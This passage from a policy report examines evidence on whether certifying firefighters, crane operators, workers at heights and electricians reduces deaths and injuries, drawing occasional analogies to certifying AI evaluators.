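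Demers found no comprehensive national guidance on training fires. None of the manuals he checked mentioned highly combustible interiors, although fibreboard had played a major part in several well-known fires. Investigators understood the danger, but the people who taught firefighters had not learned of it. An examination based on the manuals would not have covered it, much as AISI's staff could not have learned from common practice about the risk in the settings behind their 2026 incident.

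Ignorance was part of the problem, but the department also failed to follow its own manual, which put the assistant chief for training in charge of hazardous drills. He took no direct part in setting up this drill, and during the exercise he helped deliver ten more tyres and then left.

The City of Boulder credits the tragedy with leading to NFPA 1403, a national standard for live-fire training. Gurr's *NFPA 1403 Live-Fire Evolutions at Fire Service Training Centers* dates the first edition to 1986. A later edition required departments to remove low-density fibreboard before setting fire to a building. It also required students to have basic firefighting skills before they moved on to the more dangerous live-fire stage. IAFC's *NFPA 1400* (2025) notes that NFPA has since merged 1403 into a broader training standard, NFPA 1400.

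On 25 September 2001 a 19-year-old volunteer firefighter died in a drill at Lairdsville, New York. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, published its findings in *Volunteer Fire Fighter Dies and Two Others Are Injured During Live-Burn Training* (2002). The volunteer had joined a few weeks earlier, had no formal training, and was reportedly wearing breathing apparatus in a fire for the first time. He and another firefighter were upstairs in a derelict house, playing trapped colleagues for a rescue team to find.

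| Precaution that NIOSH drew from NFPA 1403 | What happened at Lairdsville |
|---|---|
| Nobody plays a victim inside the building | Two firefighters lay under a table-tennis table upstairs |
| Students have basic firefighting training | The man who died had none |
| Safety officers have no other duties | One of them was also responsible for lighting the fire |
| Instructors light one fire at a time | One man lit a barrel upstairs; another then lit a foam mattress below |
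| A hose full of water is ready before ignition | Nobody had laid out a hose |
| Exit routes stay clear of fire | The mattress lay beside the stairs |

The fire travelled up the stairs as if through a chimney. The volunteer died of smoke inhalation and two other firefighters suffered severe burns.

Instructors in Boulder had no written guidance, but such guidance had existed for 15 years by the time of the Lairdsville fire. Certifying the recruit first would have kept him out of the house until he had basic skills, but it would not have put a competent person in charge of the fire. According to NIOSH, the local authority had no procedure for deciding whether an instructor was qualified.

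More experienced people also died in later training. In July 2002, two career firefighters, one of them a lieutenant, died in Florida while practising a search in a vacant building, according to NIOSH's *Career Lieutenant and Fire Fighter Die in a Flashover* (2003). In 2005, an officer was fatally injured at a Pennsylvania training academy, in a structure meant for practice fires. He was adding wooden pallets to a basement fire before the last exercise of a five-day course, according to NIOSH's *Career Officer Injured During a Live Fire Evolution at a Training Academy*.

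Fire Engineering's *Live-Fire Training LODDs* argues that few departments followed NFPA 1403 and that most live-fire training accidents involved instructors inexperienced in such drills. It adds that neither seniority nor a general instructor's post qualifies someone to run a live-fire drill. HSE gives a similar warning about diving qualifications. Massachusetts has gone further than most voluntary schemes by mandating live-fire rules based on NFPA 1403. The state applies them to certification examinations as well as lessons, since a realistic examination can injure the candidate.

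### What federal investigators could change

In the Lairdsville investigation, the U.S. Fire Administration, a federal agency that supports local fire services, told NIOSH of the death two days after it happened. Three NIOSH staff visited in December, interviewed officers and reviewed the training records of the dead and injured men. The fire department that had run the drill had disbanded, and the investigators could not obtain its written procedures. Their report came out 13 months after the death and matched its recommendations to particular clauses of NFPA's standards.

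Other departments could then use the report to check their own drills, but NIOSH could not compel them to. It urged states to require a permit before anyone burned a donated building for practice, and had to repeat the advice after the Florida deaths. The U.S. Fire Administration also sent investigators to major incidents, but it had no regulatory power either. It consulted local authorities before going and let them review its draft. This probably made departments more willing to cooperate, but it gave the people under examination an early say in the findings.

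Other agencies have continued the process. IAFC's *NFPA 1010* describes a fire aboard a cargo ship at Port Newark, New Jersey, that killed two firefighters and exposed weaknesses in marine training. The fire was one of several incidents that led the National Transportation Safety Board to urge fire organisations to adopt updated NFPA standards. Boulder had led to a new standard, but after Lairdsville and Port Newark, investigators mostly asked people to use standards that NFPA had already written or revised.

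### What the death figures measure

NFPA counted 64 on-duty firefighter deaths in 2018, about half the annual number when its study began in the late 1970s. Richard Campbell, who leads the study, told Occupational Health & Safety (2026) that the long-term trend has been consistently downward. Americans also report fewer than half as many fires as they did in the late 1970s, so firefighters risk dying in one less often.

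Recent totals are harder to interpret because NFPA and the U.S. Fire Administration count differently. The NFPA figures below come from Occupational Health & Safety (2025), Security Sales & Integration's *NFPA Report* and NVFC's *NFPA Releases Report on Fatal Firefighter Injuries in the U.S. for 2025*. The others come from the U.S. Fire Administration and Firehouse's *Cardiovascular Events Leading Cause of Firefighter Deaths in 2025* (2026).

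| | NFPA, 2024 | Fire Administration, 2024 | NFPA, 2025 | Fire Administration, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 62 | 72 | 83 | 76 |
| Heart attacks (NFPA) or cardiovascular events (Fire Administration) | 30 | 42 | 45 | 38 |
| Deaths from work at a fire | 20 | 26 | – | – |
| Deaths from training | 11 | 12 | – | – |

Firefighter deaths rose by 34% between 2018 and 2025 according to NFPA, and by 6% according to the Fire Administration, whose figures may still change. Daily Dispatch reports that NFPA widened its definition in 2022 to include deaths within 24 hours of duty. Without the 18 deaths from heart attacks after duty, NFPA's total for 2025 falls from 83 to 65, almost the same as in 2018.

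Heart attacks account for more than half of the firefighter deaths NFPA counted in 2025. A skills examination cannot detect heart disease. NFPA 1010 requires a medical assessment before training begins, but someone who passes it at 20 may have heart disease at 55. Annual medical checks and fitness programmes, which Campbell recommends, address this risk more directly than another practical test would.

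Crashes killed another 13 people in 2025, according to KBSI's *83 U.S. firefighters died on duty or within 24 hours of duty*. Certification is somewhat relevant to these deaths, since the Massachusetts examination treats fastening a seatbelt before the fire engine moves as a critical step, and NFPA sets separate requirements for drivers. Other road deaths have little to do with what examiners test. In July 2025, floodwater swept a 66-year-old Texas volunteer fire chief off the road on his way to a call, according to the Texas State Fire Marshal's Office.

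Heart attacks and crashes caused about 70% of firefighter deaths in 2025. Even if certification prevented half of the deaths from poor technique inside burning buildings, a rise in fatal heart attacks could keep the total from falling.

Comparing deaths among volunteers and career firefighters, who more often need a certificate, is also difficult. In 2025, 45 volunteers and 34 career firefighters died, but 16 of the volunteers had heart attacks after going off duty. Excluding all such deaths leaves 29 volunteers and at least 32 career firefighters, making the career total higher. Neither comparison accounts for group size or workload. Most American firefighters are volunteers, but career crews generally answer more calls.

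There is little direct evidence on how certification affects injuries. Most of it comes from investigations like those at Boulder and Lairdsville, which can establish that someone's lack of a skill contributed to a death. They cannot show how much certification lowers the risk, because investigators do not examine the drills and fires where uncertified people were unharmed. There seems to be no published study comparing injuries among certified and uncertified firefighters doing the same work.

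Such a study would have to account for selection effects. Departments with enough money to certify everyone may also have better equipment and larger crews, which would make certification look more effective than it is. Departments may also send certified firefighters into the most dangerous parts of a fire, which would make it look less effective.

Researchers could instead compare states that made certification compulsory with states that did not, before and after the change. Deaths are too rare for this comparison. NFPA recorded only 18 deaths from traumatic injury nationwide in 2024, or about one per state every three years. Even if a rule halved them, it would take decades to see a clear effect in one state. Injuries are much more common, so researchers could detect an effect sooner, but only if departments recorded injuries consistently, along with each person's certification and hours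 spent fighting fires.

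## Crane operators

The evidence on crane operators comes closest to a before-and-after comparison of certification, which researchers have not made for firefighters. Ontario, California and British Columbia each began requiring certificates at a known time, and the United States later required them on construction sites nationwide. Crane deaths are also easier to interpret than firefighters' heart attacks, because an overturned crane or a dropped load causes harm immediately and often follows a mistake by someone on the site.

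The evidence on whether certification reduces deaths still conflicts. Deaths fell by about 80% in Ontario and California after certification became compulsory, but the national figures show no distinct effect from the federal rule.

### The 2010 federal rule

Federal rules used to let American construction firms decide who was fit to operate a crane, although some states issued licences. In 2003 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set up a committee to negotiate stricter rules. Its members included employers, unions, crane makers, insurers and an organisation that trained and tested operators. According to OSHA's *Cranes and Derricks in Construction* (2018), the committee considered the existing requirements ineffective and wanted written and practical tests, with an accredited third party to verify them.

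The resulting rule took effect in November 2010. It gave operators four years to obtain a certificate, and OSHA later postponed the deadline twice, to November 2018. Most operators were expected to go to an independent testing organisation, though an employer could run its own tests if an outside auditor approved them. Operators in places with an adequate state or local licence needed that licence instead.

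A certificate from an independent tester lasted five years and remained valid when the operator changed jobs. The tester had to renew its own accreditation at least every three years. OSHA rejected a request to let housebuilders certify their own operators because it doubted that most small firms had the expertise to write a reliable test.

The National Commission for the Certification of Crane Operators (NCCCO), a nonprofit, introduced the first nationally accredited scheme in 1996. *Raising the Standard for Crane Safety* (Peters, 2009), written by a crane trainer who sat on NCCCO's written exam committee, describes the examinations shortly before the federal rule. Candidates for mobile crane certification had 90 minutes to answer 90 general questions, and then took a 26-question paper on a particular kind of crane. About a quarter of the general paper and a third of the specialist paper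 covered load charts, the manufacturer's tables of how much a crane can safely lift in each position.

The practical examination had four tasks. The candidate stopped the heavy ball on the end of the hoist line inside a circle, placed it in barrels, followed hand signals and steered a test weight through a zigzag corridor. The examiner recorded the performance but did not decide who passed.

One labour organisation wanted candidates to have 1,000 hours of experience or training before they took the tests, because neither test covered bad weather, crowded sites or the operator's judgement. OSHA rejected this, partly because the organisation had not explained why 1,000 hours was the right number. Britain, by contrast, required such experience of its bell divers.

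### Why employers wanted a second check

Under the 2010 rule, employers' duty to make sure their operators were competent was due to end on the day certification became compulsory, which surprised much of the industry. From then on, a firm could legally have let anyone with the right certificate operate a crane.

Between 2013 and 2015, OSHA's staff held more than 40 meetings, calls and site visits with construction firms, crane rental companies, unions, insurers and others, and wrote up 28 of them. No company representative would let an operator run one of the firm's cranes based on a certificate alone. Several people compared certification to a learner's permit. According to OSHA's summary, most company representatives had not realised that the rule would stop requiring any further assessment.

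These views came from firms willing to talk to their regulator, and a firm that relied entirely on certificates had little reason to say so. But the interviewees had specific reasons for their caution. Companies told OSHA that new operators typically took one to three years to become fully qualified, starting with small cranes and simple lifts. Two interviewees feared that certificates would make contractors less vigilant by falsely assuring them that an operator was ready.

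The International Union of Operating Engineers, which represents crane operators, listed skills the practical examination left out, including lifting a load the operator cannot see, working near power lines or from a barge, judging the wind, and sharing a lift with another crane. One of the union's local branches pointed out that nobody could afford to reproduce every such situation on a training site.

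A certified crane operator can still be unqualified to operate a particular crane. Deep South Crane & Rigging assigned an operator to a crane of a type he was certified to operate, but its controls and operation differed significantly from those he knew. The crane collapsed, killing four people, and operator error contributed to the collapse. A federal review commission found that he was not qualified to operate that crane, and an appeals court upheld the finding in 2013.

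In a 2014 analysis that OSHA quotes, Haag Engineering, a firm that investigates accidents, considered whether operators should need a certificate for each crane model. It concluded that writing examinations for existing models would take decades, while manufacturers brought out new ones every year. It recommended that certificates cover the type of crane and that employers check whether an operator could handle the particular machine. AI models change faster than cranes, so employers of AI evaluators might also need to check whether an evaluator can handle a particular model.

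In 2018 OSHA made the employer's duty to evaluate crane operators permanent. An operator now needs training, a certificate or licence, and an evaluation by the employer on the equipment and work they will be assigned. The employer must document the evaluation and provide more training when a new machine or task requires it. OSHA estimated that the changes would cost about $1.6 million a year for 117,130 operators, or $14 each. The figure is low because most employers were already evaluating their operators.

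The same revision removed the 2010 rule's requirement, not yet in force, that an independent tester's certificate state both the type of crane and the lifting capacity it covered. One employer complained that its operator had passed a test for cranes up to 21 tons and then had to take an entirely different exam to operate a 23-ton crane. Another commenter estimated that about 83% of certified operators would not have met the capacity requirement.

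OSHA asked for evidence that certifying operators by crane capacity made lifts safer, and nobody produced any. Dropping the capacity requirement saved an estimated $25.7 million in extra certificates. The 2010 committee included experienced people from across the industry, and no public comment on its proposal asked OSHA to remove the requirement. A panel of experts can therefore agree on a detailed standard that may do little for safety.

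OSHA kept the certificate despite requests to abolish it. Its staff thought that leaving employers to judge competence had already failed before 2010, and that certification and employer evaluation caught different weaknesses. An independent examination can identify an operator who cannot read a load chart, even if the employer is in a hurry to fill the job. The employer can then check whether an operator who reads the chart well also knows the controls.

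### Ontario and California

OSHA relied on the opinions of experienced people in the industry and on two sets of accident figures when it wrote the 2010 rule. The older set came from Ontario, which standardised compulsory training and licensing for crane operators from 1979 and required them of all new operators by 1982. According to the National Safety Council's *Certification in Crane Operations*, a Construction Safety Association of Ontario study covering 1969 to 2002 reported that crane deaths fell by nearly 81%.

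A building industry representative objected that the study did not meet federal standards for information quality. OSHA conceded that the study was not peer-reviewed but called it the "best available statistical data" on independent certification. A trade association suggested that deaths had fallen because Ontario could issue citations to individual workers. OSHA replied that Ontario had held this power only since 1990, and that it could already revoke operators' licences before the new training system began.

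That rules out one rival explanation, but deaths may have been falling anyway. If they were falling by 4% a year, the rate later recorded in American construction, the yearly average would have roughly halved between 1969–78 and 1979–2002 without any new rule. The reported fall was much larger, so something else probably helped. Without a comparison group, the study could not show whether that was certification, better cranes or safer building sites.

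California's figures cover a shorter period, so a long-term trend would affect them less. The state began requiring certificates for operators of mobile and tower cranes in June 2005, and officials compared accidents in the three years before and after. NCCCO (2008) published the results.

| Type of accident | Deaths, 2002–05 | Deaths, 2005–08 | Injury cases, 2002–05 | Injury cases, 2005–08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
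| Contact with high-voltage lines | 5 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Struck by a load | 4 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| Mobile crane overturned | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 2 | 30 | 13 |

A fall from 10 deaths to 2 looks dramatic, but the numbers are small enough to ask whether it was luck. Suppose that the risk never changed. Each of the 12 deaths would then have been equally likely to come before or after June 2005, like heads or tails. The probability of two or fewer in the later period is

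(1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² = 79 / 4,096 ≈ 0.019

The three numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways that none, one or two of the 12 deaths could fall in the later period. Doubling the result to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.04. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 26 attempts.

The calculation does not show why the risk changed. Californian housebuilding slumped during the later period, which may have meant fewer lifts. The state also had to use judgement to exclude accidents that did not involve a crane requiring a certified operator. A long-term national decline of 4% a year would explain a drop of only about 12% over three years, so it is not a sufficient explanation.

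The pattern of accidents also slightly weakens the claim that certification caused the improvement. Injury cases from overturned cranes rose from five to six, although a large part of the examination covered load charts, which show when a crane is in danger of tipping. Most of the improvement came from fewer people being struck by loads. With so few cases, neither figure is strong evidence about a particular skill.

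Selective reporting is harder to rule out. Peters counted 14 states with certification laws by 2009. If certification had made no difference in any of them, and each had recorded 12 deaths over a similar period, there would have been a 24% chance that at least one state showed a fall as large as California's. Nothing indicates that anyone searched the states for the best result. But NCCCO had much more reason to publicise a success than a failure, and its executive director presented the Californian figures to the state's safety board alongside a state engineer. The engineer called the trend positive and added that statistics might not give a complete picture.

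### British Columbia's comparison group

British Columbia introduced its certification programme for crane operators in 2008. An assessor watches the operator work a familiar crane at the normal worksite, so the test resembles the job more closely than one that involves steering a weight through a zigzag corridor. The assessment also covers part of what American employers must now check themselves.

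WorkSafeBC, British Columbia's workplace safety regulator, examined claims from 2004 to 2018 for injuries that kept someone off work. Claims fell significantly for the classes of crane that required a certified operator, but not in the same way for classes that required no certificate, such as the overhead cranes that run along rails in factories. Crane and Hoist Canada's *B.C.'s unique Crane Operator Certification Program* (2022) reports that crane operators' average total hours had almost doubled by 2009–13, so a shortage of work does not explain the drop. Crane injuries also fell more than injuries overall in the industries that used cranes.

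This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after count, because a general improvement in the province's workplaces should have reduced injuries on both groups of cranes. But the two groups work in different conditions. An overhead crane in a factory lifts similar loads along a fixed route, whereas a mobile crane may move to a different building site every week. New safety measures for building sites could have reduced claims for mobile cranes without affecting those for overhead cranes.

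BC Crane Safety, which runs the certification programme, wrote the article and published no claim counts. Outside researchers cannot tell from the article how large the drop was, or whether the uncertified group was too small to show one.

The province has since found gaps in its system. Seven workers died in crane accidents in the five years to March 2026, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026). Tower cranes had increased from 261 in 2021 to a peak of 409 in 2024, so the number of deaths does not show that each crane became more dangerous. But the law required certificates only from operators, not from people who owned, erected, maintained or dismantled cranes. The government announced a licensing and permit scheme to cover those responsible for crane work.

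The regulator also tightened the operators' examination. WorkSafeBC's *Tower crane safety strategy* reports that in August 2025 the test for a provisional certificate, whose holders must work under supervision, grew from 23 questions to 40. The testing body also brought back test papers on load charts and rigging, the work of attaching a load to the crane. The compulsory certificate had not guaranteed that its holders were tested on either subject. Barrett and Thomas (2026) note in *Ask an officer* that employers in the province must still check the competence of every operator, including experienced ones.

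### The national figures

The broadest American study is by the National Safety Council, a safety nonprofit, in partnership with NCCCO's own foundation. It uses official counts of fatal injuries from 1997 to 2024, except for two years the government did not release. Crane deaths in construction averaged 36 a year up to 2010 and 17.4 afterwards, and the death rate fell from 0.53 to 0.26 per 100,000 workers.

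To find out whether the federal rule had caused this, the council used a method called interrupted time series. An analyst fits a trend to the years before a change, extends it into the years after, and looks for a sudden step or a new slope. A simple version is

log D = a + bt + cR

where D is the expected number of deaths in a year, a is the starting level, t is the number of years since the series began and b is the trend. R is 0 before the rule and 1 after it, so c measures any step that coincides with the rule. If the rule had quickly saved many lives, c would be clearly negative.

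The council found that deaths were already falling by about 4% a year. It found no statistically significant sudden change in deaths in 2010, when the rule took effect, or in 2018, when OSHA completed the revision and certification became compulsory. Different versions of the model produced the same result.

The earlier trend accounts for most of the difference between the two averages. The midpoints of 1997–2010 and 2011–2024 are 14 years apart. If deaths had kept falling by 4% a year, the average would have dropped from 36 to about 20 over that time even if OSHA had done nothing. The actual average was 17.4, and chance, the recession or the rule could each explain the remaining gap.

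The test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even if the underlying risk stays at 20 deaths a year, chance alone will usually produce annual totals from 12 to 29, so a rule that prevented two or three deaths a year would be hard to detect in 26 annual counts.

OSHA had expected a much larger effect. EHS Today's *OSHA Publishes Cranes and Derricks Final Rule* (2010) reports the agency's forecast that the whole rule, including new requirements for ground conditions and power lines, would prevent 22 deaths a year. If the rule had prevented that many, construction would have had nearly 40 crane deaths a year without it, more than before 2010. Some of the discrepancy arises because OSHA started from a higher estimate of crane deaths than the official series contains, but the forecast still looks optimistic.

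Voluntary certification makes the timing harder to interpret. By 2010 many operators had already taken the tests because a state, an insurer, a contractor or their own employer wanted them to. If certificates saved lives, some of the benefit would have come before the federal rule and been included in the trend the council used as its baseline. The series also starts in 1997, a year after NCCCO's scheme began, so it contains no period without nationally accredited certificates.

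Boafo (2014), in *Appraisal of Crane Safety Preparedness*, compared American crane accidents from 2002 to 2012 and found no significant link between the new rule and the level of deaths or injuries. But certification only became compulsory six years after those data end, so the comparison mainly tests the rule's other provisions.

The council argues that the lack of a step change in deaths does not show that certification had no effect, and it describes the long decline as "consistent with" the combined effect of certification, training, regulation and other improvements. That is fair, but the decline is also consistent with certificates having done nothing while cranes and site management improved. Crane death rates in construction fell by 71% between 1997 and 2024, compared with 26% for workplace deaths overall. Something probably made crane work in particular safer, but the study cannot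 show what it was.

A partner with an interest in certificates can influence a study's questions and the way its results are presented. Here the main statistical result was disappointing for NCCCO, which makes it easier to trust. The accompanying survey deserves more suspicion. The council sent it to a mailing list of about 42,500 people certified by NCCCO, advertised it through other channels and used 376 responses. Of the respondents, 91% agreed that working with certified people made sites safer. The same proportion thought certification improved career prospects, so many had a personal reason to value it.

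Among respondents who had worked with cranes before November 2018, 63% thought that incidents had become less frequent since certification became compulsory. Deaths had been falling for two decades, so the respondents may have been right, but their recollections are not enough to separate the effect of the rule from that trend.

The operators' answers about themselves are a little more informative. After certification, 73% felt more confident about using load charts and 61% about handling loads safely. This difference fits what employers had told OSHA, that the certificate tested basic knowledge better than skill on the job. But confidence is weaker evidence of skill than a test result, and operators who become more confident without improving could be more likely to have an accident.

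Most of the potential benefit of certifying crane operators goes to people outside the cab. Operators accounted for 29% of those killed in crane accidents between 2015 and 2024. In Haag Engineering's collection of 507 accidents, which probably overrepresents large ones, they were 28 of the 141 employees who died. The others included people who attach loads, give signals or work underneath. An operator's fear of injury does not fully protect them, which strengthens the case for making the certificate compulsory. The certificate's effect is limited, however, because federal law does not require the riggers who attach loads to be certified, and a competent operator may lift a load that someone else has fastened badly.

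## Fall-prevention training and electricians' licences

Most of the crane studies compared accidents before and after a rule. Studies of falls in Ontario and of American electricians also looked at workers elsewhere whose rules did not change. These studies bear on how a certificate might prevent accidents. The training may teach people something useful, the prospect of a test may make them take the training seriously, or the certificate may work mainly by excluding people who cannot pass.

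### Ontario's one-day course

On 24 December 2009 a suspended platform collapsed in Ontario, and four construction workers fell 30 metres to their deaths. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *IWH evaluation of the effectiveness of the Ontario working-at-heights training standard* (2023), an expert panel then urged the province to prioritise compulsory fall-protection training. A new training standard took effect in April 2015, and workers who already had some training had until October 2017 to pass the new course.

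Ontario had required such training since 2001, but had not specified its length or content or required a test. Some courses were brief and gave no practice with equipment. The 2015 rules set learning objectives, added tests, restricted teaching to approved providers and required a refresher after three years. Researchers could therefore measure the effect of replacing loosely defined training with a standard course, but not the effect of training people who would otherwise have had none.

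The Government of Ontario's current standard requires at least three hours of theory and three and a half hours of practice, with no more than 12 learners to an instructor. Learners may take the theory by live video, but must attend the practical part in person. They need 75% in a written test, and the evaluator goes through any wrong answers with them.

Workers must also demonstrate four skills: inspecting equipment for damage, putting on and taking off a harness, staying attached while moving between anchors, and calculating how much clear space a fall would need. The calculation must include the slack in the line and the distance the shock absorber stretches. A worker who underestimates the space needed may "bottom out", or hit the ground even though the harness works properly.

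### Falls in Ontario and the other provinces

The Institute for Work & Health, a Toronto research body that the province helps to fund, studied compensation claims for injuries that kept construction workers off work. *Evaluation of the Ontario mandatory working-at-heights training requirement in construction* (Robson, Landsman and colleagues, 2024) compared claims from 2012–14 with those from 2017–19. It separated the falls that the course was meant to prevent, such as those from roofs and ladders, from other falls, such as those on stairs. The other nine provinces had not changed their training rules.

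*Preventing falls from heights in construction* (Robson 2022) reports the results as ratios. A ratio of 0.81 means the later injury rate was 81% of the earlier one. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of injury | Ontario | Other provinces |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted falls | 0.81 (0.75–0.90) | 0.94 (0.90–0.98) |
| Untargeted falls | 1.12 (1.06–1.19) | 1.04 (1.01–1.06) |
| Other acute injuries | 1.00 (0.96–1.04) | 0.96 (0.94–0.97) |

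Targeted falls became less common everywhere, so the whole 19% decline in Ontario cannot be credited to the new course. Dividing one ratio by the other removes the change that the provinces shared:

0.81 / 0.94 ≈ 0.86

Ontario's rate was thus about 14% lower than it would have been if it had followed the other provinces. The published intervals imply a range of roughly 5% to 22%.

Falls that the training did not target rose by 12% in Ontario and 4% elsewhere, which may mean that Ontario's building sites had become busier or more dangerous. Adjusting for that difference raises the estimated benefit to about 20%, and adjusting for other acute injuries instead gives about 17%. But if clerks had begun to record some falls from heights as other kinds of fall, targeted falls would have gone down and untargeted falls up without anyone being safer. The 14% estimate, which makes neither adjustment,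 is therefore more cautious.

*Safer work practices, lower injury rates maintained two years after Ontario's working-at-heights* (Institute for Work & Health, 2023) estimates the decline at about 320 fewer injuries over three years. That figure is based on the full 19% decline, and counting only the improvement beyond that of the other provinces gives about 220. Robson also told OHS Canada that the change had avoided four deaths (*Injuries from falls from heights dropped after Ontario made training standardized*, 2023), but her team's first evaluation had found too few deaths for statistical analysis.

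### Other explanations for the decline

The evidence hardest to reconcile with a training effect comes from outside construction. Robson and Mustard (2019), in *Evaluation of the Implementation and Effectiveness of the Ontario Working at Heights*, compared 2012–14 with 2017 alone. The rate of targeted falls dropped by 19.6% in construction, but by 27.2% in manufacturing and 27.9% in retail and wholesale trade. The new training requirement covered construction projects, and fewer than 4% of learners came from manufacturing. Something other than the training seems to have reduced falls from heights across Ontario. If that factor was specific to Ontario, comparing the province's builders with builders elsewhere would not control for it.

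Targeted falls declined more in small construction firms than in large ones. The decline was 36.7% in firms with fewer than five workers and 12.3% in firms with 50 or more. In the larger firms, other injuries declined almost as much as targeted falls. A standard course might well help most in small firms, where earlier training was probably worst. But other acute injuries also declined by 21.9% in the smallest firms, so part of their improvement was unrelated to heights.

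Surveys of the workers suggest how the course might have helped. The Institute for Work & Health's *Ontario's working-at-heights training led to safer practices, reduced injury claims rates* (2019) reports how often 633 learners said they followed 12 safety practices before and after training. Ten practices improved, and workers reported taking more care with equipment that limits the harm from a fall. The two that barely changed were methods of preventing falls: using guardrails in preference to equipment that catches a falling worker, and using a restraint that stops the worker from reaching the edge.

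The average score on a ten-question knowledge test rose from 6.8 before the course to 9.5 immediately after it. Two years later it was 7.5, a loss of about three-quarters of the gain, but the safer habits workers reported had not declined. Much of what they forgot concerned regulations, such as which section of the law covers fall protection, and they still knew which ladder to use. They were also less sure what a rescue plan should contain, which is a more concerning gap. Only 296 workers answered the later survey, and they may have been more conscientious than the rest.

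Retesting these workers on the same ten questions would have suggested that they had become much less safe, though their own accounts of their work showed no such decline. A renewal exam for AI evaluators that focused on the wording of rules could likewise fail people who still test models well.

Better equipment may also have contributed. In a survey of construction employers, about 40% said the training had led them to buy new fall protection equipment, and 28% said employees tied themselves to an anchor more often. Only 15% of the employers approached took part. Government inspectors were enforcing the new rules at the same time, so the claims data cannot show how much effect each change had.

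Excluding unqualified workers probably had the least effect. Learners averaged 9.5 out of 10 on the knowledge test, so few can have failed the course for lack of knowledge. The written and practical tests may still have helped by making providers teach the whole syllabus and learners pay attention. Forgery also weakens exclusion, as it does in diving. In March 2026 the Ontario Ministry of Labour (2026) drew attention to an alert about fraudulent training cards.

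Falls have continued to kill trained workers. *Construction Death Review* (2025), led by Ontario's Chief Coroner, counted 131 deaths from falls in construction between 2009 and 2024 and concluded that they were still occurring "at a consistent rate". It looked closely at 26 deaths from 2017 to 2023. IHSA's *Key findings on fall fatalities from Ontario’s Construction Death Review Committee* reports that almost 77% of the dead workers who had been exposed to a drop of more than three metres had taken the fall-prevention course, but 63% were using no fall protection or using it incorrectly.

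The 77% alone does not show that training failed, because the share of living workers who had taken the course also matters. The institute estimated that about 70% of all Ontario construction workers had taken it by late 2017. If the share was the same among people working at heights, trained workers were about 1.4 times as likely to die as untrained ones. But more than 90% of employers said that everyone who used fall protection had enrolled in or completed the course. If 90% of those at risk had taken it, trained workers were about 0.4 times as likely to die as untrained ones. Either estimate would be rough because there were only 26 deaths.

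Other provinces have since taken up the idea. The Workers Compensation Board of Manitoba endorses courses with the same three-hour minimum for theory, and WorkSafe Saskatchewan's *Working at Heights Training Standard* (2026) sets a similar minimum. Researchers could use these changes to check the Ontario result.

### Licensed electricians in the United States

The economists Morris Kleiner and Kyoung Won Park studied American electricians from 1992 to 2007. An earlier version of their work, CPWR's *Occupational Licensing and Injuries and Death in Construction* (2010), also covered plumbers. The number of states that licensed electricians, counting the District of Columbia, rose from 38 to 45 over the period. In the other states, cities or counties might issue licences, or there might be none.

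Kleiner and Park scored each state's law from zero to five, with one point for each of these requirements: a minimum age or level of education, an apprenticeship, a written exam, a practical exam and continuing education. They then used federal records of injuries and deaths to estimate an equation of this form:

y = βR + γX + δ + η + ε

Here y is the injury or death rate in a state in a given year, R is the state's licensing rule or score, and X is measured conditions such as unemployment and workforce age. δ accounts for lasting differences between states, η accounts for nationwide changes in a given year, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The estimate of β therefore depends on whether injury or death rates changed differently in states that altered their rules.

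Kleiner and Park found no reliable sign that licensing made electricians safer. Each extra requirement was associated with 1.1 more reported injuries per 100 electricians a year, a statistically significant increase. They suspected that licensing had led to better record-keeping of injuries, since it is hard to see how an apprenticeship would make the work more dangerous. Licensing also had no general effect on how long injured electricians stayed off work.

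Firms can overlook a sprained wrist more easily than a death, so uneven reporting should distort the death figures less. Each extra requirement was associated with 0.06 fewer deaths per 10,000 electricians a year, with a standard error of 0.31. The 95% interval runs from about 0.7 fewer deaths to 0.6 more, compared with an average rate of about 2.2. A requirement could have prevented a quarter of deaths without the analysis detecting it.

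The comparison between having a state licence and not having one is weaker still. Only three states went from no licensing to a state licence: Tennessee in 2000, Louisiana in 2004 and Massachusetts in 2007, the last year of the data. The interval for the effect of a state licence on deaths is so wide that it includes preventing all of them. "No significant effect" is a fair description of this result, but the result does not show that licensing doesn't work.

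Kleiner and Park also tried to separate the effects of individual licensing requirements, which could in principle distinguish training from testing. Practical exams were associated with 4.6 fewer injuries per 100 electricians, an impossibly large reduction for 2007, when the national rate was 2.4. They were also associated with more deaths. In their list of state laws, only Alabama and Arizona required a practical exam, and both did so throughout the period. Because neither state changed its requirement, the estimates are weak evidence of the exam's effect.

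Apprenticeships were associated with fewer deaths when the researchers analysed all five requirements together, but not when they analysed each one separately. One result like this among about twenty could easily be due to chance. Written exams had no clear effect on injuries or deaths. The study therefore gives no good reason to prefer training to testing, or the reverse.

Electricians spend only about 10% of their classroom time on health and safety, so a licence may improve their wiring more than their own safety. Kleiner and Park counted injuries to electricians, so their data would not include a family whose house burned down because of bad wiring.

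The effect on pay was easier to detect. Electricians in places with local licences earned about 12% more than the state rules alone would predict, and requirements such as exams and minimum education were associated with 6% to 8% higher wages. Licensing may have raised wages by making electricians more skilled, by making them scarcer, or both.

### When licensing makes electricians scarce

A shortage of licensed electricians can cancel out a gain in quality because some householders then put up with old wiring and others do the work themselves.

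Suppose a town has 1,000 wiring jobs a year. Electricians do 900 of them and leave a dangerous fault in 1%, while householders do 100 and leave one in 10%. That makes 9 + 10 = 19 faults. A strict licence halves the electricians' fault rate but raises their prices, so householders take over another 50 jobs. Electricians now leave about 4 faults in 850 jobs and householders leave 15 in 150, so the total is still about 19. If householders took over more than about 50 extra jobs, the licence would increase the number of faults.

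*Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received* (1981), by the economists Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston, found higher rates of electrocution in areas with stricter licensing, according to Stokes's *Electrician Licensing In Missouri*. Empower Mississippi's *Does occupational licensing protect the public?* reports that licensing reduced the number of journeyman electricians, who have finished their apprenticeship, and that electrocutions were more common where this had happened. Places with fewer plumbers also had higher retail sales of plumbing supplies per house, which is consistent with more people fixing their own pipes.

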